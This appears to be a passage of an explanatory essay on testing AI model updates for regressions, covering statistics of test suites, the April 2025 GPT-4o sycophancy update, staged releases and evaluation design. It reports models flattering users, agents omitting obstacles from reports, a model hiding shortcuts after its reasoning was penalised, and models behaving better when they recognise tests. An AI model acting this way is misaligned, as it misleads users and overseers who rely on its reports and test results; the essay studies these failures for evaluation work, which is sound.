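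If a robot has no failures in n trials, a developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. HARP-Bench runs each task 100 times, so a robot with no collisions in a task could still have a true collision rate as high as 3%. Simulation makes 3,000 trials practical, but the limit then applies only to simulated people.

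The result also applies only to the version tested, so a developer who retrains a robot has to test it again. Zhou and colleagues note that their 100 runs vary the conditions but not the training, so they don't show how much two robots trained by the same recipe would differ.

### What flips show that averages hide

Suppose an assistant answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after a change, having lost 20 correct answers and gained 20 others. If 15 of the lost answers were warnings about the same blood thinner, patients who take it are worse off even though the average is unchanged.

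Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, make this argument about knowledge in general, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared models before and after further training, in nearly 30 combinations of model and method, on 12 public benchmarks. They counted answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more in culture and general knowledge, while many mathematics answers went from wrong to right. Averaging over those subjects would have let the gains in mathematics offset the losses in culture. Larger models tended to forget less.

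Some of the skills that seemed lost were probably still present but hard to measure. When asked who was president of the US, a model specialised for programming might answer and then write code, making its answer hard for the scoring program to find.

Luck also causes flips on multiple-choice questions. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options, so that

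share of lucky guesses = share of wrong answers ÷ (k − 1)

If a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, 6.7 of those percentage points would come from lucky guesses. To estimate how many lucky answers turn into wrong ones, the researchers multiply this share by the overall error rate after training. If accuracy stays at 80%, the result is 6.7% × 20% = 1.3%, which they subtract from the observed forgetting.

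This correction looks too small. If training changes nothing that the model knows, and the model guesses afresh on the questions it guessed on before, three quarters of the 6.7% of answers that were right by luck will become wrong. That is 5% of all answers, so subtracting 1.3 points still leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting. Real models often repeat the same wrong answer instead of guessing afresh, which makes these chance changes rarer, so the true error is hard to know.

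The developer can avoid the formula by running the old version twice. Many models choose their words partly at random, so some items will flip even when nothing has changed. If 3% of items flip between two runs of the old version and 4% flip between the old and new versions, most of the flips are noise. The developer can then check whether losses outnumber gains or cluster in one subject. If there are 25 flips, someone can read them all in an afternoon, which is the quickest way to notice if the losses all concern one drug.

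### When twenty suites must all pass

If a developer tests each of 20 skills with its own suite and requires a new version to pass them all, almost every good version will be rejected when each suite has 80% power and the results are independent. A harmless change would pass all 20 with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. In practice, people respond by rerunning the suites that failed or deciding that some of them didn't matter, and the suites soon stop protecting against regressions.

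For a harmless change to have a 90% chance of passing all 20 suites, each suite needs about 99.5% power. With a 4% flip rate and a two-point margin, each suite then needs about 1,770 items instead of 620, or 35,400 in total. With only five suites, each needs 98% power and about 1,360 items, or 6,800 in total.

It is better to build a few large suites for the skills that the new manner is most likely to weaken than 20 small ones. For the hospital's brevity request, these skills would include giving warnings, stating dose limits and admitting uncertainty. The developer can still check other skills with small suites and a wider margin. With a five-point margin, a suite needs only about 280 items for 99.5% power, which is enough to detect a large drop but not a slow decline. These small suites are worth keeping because the change can weaken a skill that nobody expected it to affect.

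Averaging the 20 suites together would be a mistake. If the score for one skill falls by 20 points and the others don't change, the average falls by only one point, and the version can pass a test that allows a two-point drop.

Requiring every suite to pass doesn't weaken the protection against harmful changes. A version that has truly lost two points on warnings has only a 5% chance of passing that suite, however many others there are. Retries do weaken the protection, because a developer who tries ten harmful versions, each with a true loss equal to the margin, has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A plan can allow retries, but it has to fix their number in advance and use a stricter threshold for each attempt.

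### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved too few test suites. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had adjusted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

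Before the release, results had generally looked good in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked it.

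Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each model before release. Some were concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than this vague unease and released the model, mainly because the users in the A/B test had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

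The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which were also the basis of a reward newly added in the update's training. If people tend to vote for answers that agree with them, training on votes makes a model more agreeable, and that change then looks like an improvement in a test that measures votes.

The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't prove that the votes were the main cause. But it shows that developers have to test the combined update, even after testing each change separately.

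By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, including personality problems, block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

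These changes are sensible, but judgments such as "slightly off" are hard to act on consistently. A tester who feels this can usually find a few conversations that caused it. The developer can turn those into test items, run both versions on them and find out within a day or two whether the feeling reflects a large regression.

### Obstacles and shortcuts that go unmentioned

Two cases from 2026 concern disclosure, the skill of telling people what went wrong or how the work was really done. Its loss is easy to miss, because a report that leaves out bad news is shorter, more pleasant and often more convincing.

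OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

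According to the same announcement, the new models get better results with fewer output tokens, and an agent that has learned to write less could well drop the sentence about the missing file. But the new models differ from GPT-6 Astra in many other ways, and an agent might instead leave out obstacles because its training rewarded reports that sounded finished. Asking both generations for reports of the same fixed length would help to separate these explanations. If the difference between the generations disappears when both write 300 words, brevity is the likelier cause.

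The Codex instructions worked, which suggests that the models can still report obstacles, but people who use the models elsewhere may not have those instructions. OpenAI did at least look for the problem this time, and its safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Its release process in April 2025 had no comparable check for sycophancy.

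*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model also discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which on its own would look like a great improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

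The penalty was meant to change what the model did, not its manner, but a developer who penalises wordy or anxious reasoning could accidentally get the same result. The case also shows why a test of disclosure shouldn't just count admitted shortcuts, since the score would improve when a model stopped admitting them. The developer has to use the agent's actions, such as its commands and edited files, to identify which shortcuts it took, and then check how many of those it mentioned. This is easy for obstacles such as a missing file, because whoever writes the test already knows about them.

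### Releasing in stages

Even a good test suite leaves out most of what users will do, so the developer should release the new version to a few people first and decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the version.

Some of this testing can happen before a model is released. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant running without the separate software that checks conversations about biology. On a test of requests for help evading screening, this variant rarely refused, though earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test.

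The variants with all their safeguards had refused every time, so a test of the complete product would have shown no regression. For a skill this important, the developer should test the model both with and without its safeguards. Likewise, the hospital should test both whether its robot's controller avoids people and whether the emergency stop works when the controller fails to. If an updated model refuses everything on one test, the developer should also ask it harmless questions on the same subject, in case the fix made it refuse those too.

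It is just as easy to skip the opposite check, which tests the exact product customers will get. Anthropic took over a week to find the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026, partly because staff were using builds with other experiments switched on, one of which hid the bug in most sessions. The company now wants more employees to use the public build. It had also made three changes on different schedules for different groups of users, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline and were at first hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Making one change at a time, or at least recording which users have which changes, makes the cause of a problem much easier to find.

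A developer can also replay tasks that people gave to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in a simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with Sol, another of its models. Monitoring software flagged Astra about half as often for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Few hand-written test suites are large enough to compare models on such rare behaviour, though the result depends on how well the software recognises it.

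The next step is a limited release. Suppose the hospital gives its terser assistant to one ward, and a pharmacist checks the first 300 answers that call for a warning. The old version omits 5% of warnings, so it would miss about 15 of these. The hospital decides in advance to restore the old version if 22 or more are missing. With that threshold, the hospital has about a 5% chance of reversing a change that doesn't affect the omission rate, and about a 95% chance of reversing one that doubles it.

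But if omissions rise only from 5% to 7%, the two-point loss the earlier test was designed to rule out, this rule detects the change less than half the time. A limited release therefore can't replace the large suite. It is useful for finding large problems that nobody thought to test for, if someone reads the conversations as well as counting the omissions.

Anthropic has promised gradual releases, broader tests and "soak periods" (waits between release stages) for any change that might make its models less capable. Waiting matters because some harms take time to appear. OpenAI partly blamed the flattery in its GPT-4o update on too much attention to short-term feedback, and users may like a flattering assistant most in its first week. Developers should also keep the old version ready to run, because a rule for reversing a change is of little use if the reversal takes a month.

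### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Recent models often show signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites a finding from OpenAI's safety report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as evidence that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone can't establish that, but the worry is reasonable.

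Running both versions on the same items can still hide a regression if the new version recognises tests more often. Suppose both versions give a needed warning 99% of the time when they recognise a test. The old version recognises 20% of the items and gives the warning 90% of the time otherwise, so it scores 91.8%. The new version recognises 80% of the items and gives the warning 85% of the time otherwise, so it scores 96.2%. The score rises by 4.4 points, but patients, whose questions aren't tests, now get a needed warning 85% of the time instead of 90%. Using ten times as many items would make the developer more confident that the new version is better without correcting the error.

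Test items taken from real conversations, with the patients' permission and without their names, are harder for the assistant to recognise as tests than invented ones. The developer can also compare results from the suite with those from the first stage of the release. If the assistant leaves out 2% of warnings in the suite and 8% on the ward, either the suite is too easy or the assistant behaves better when it recognises a test. In both cases, the hospital should go by the ward's figure.
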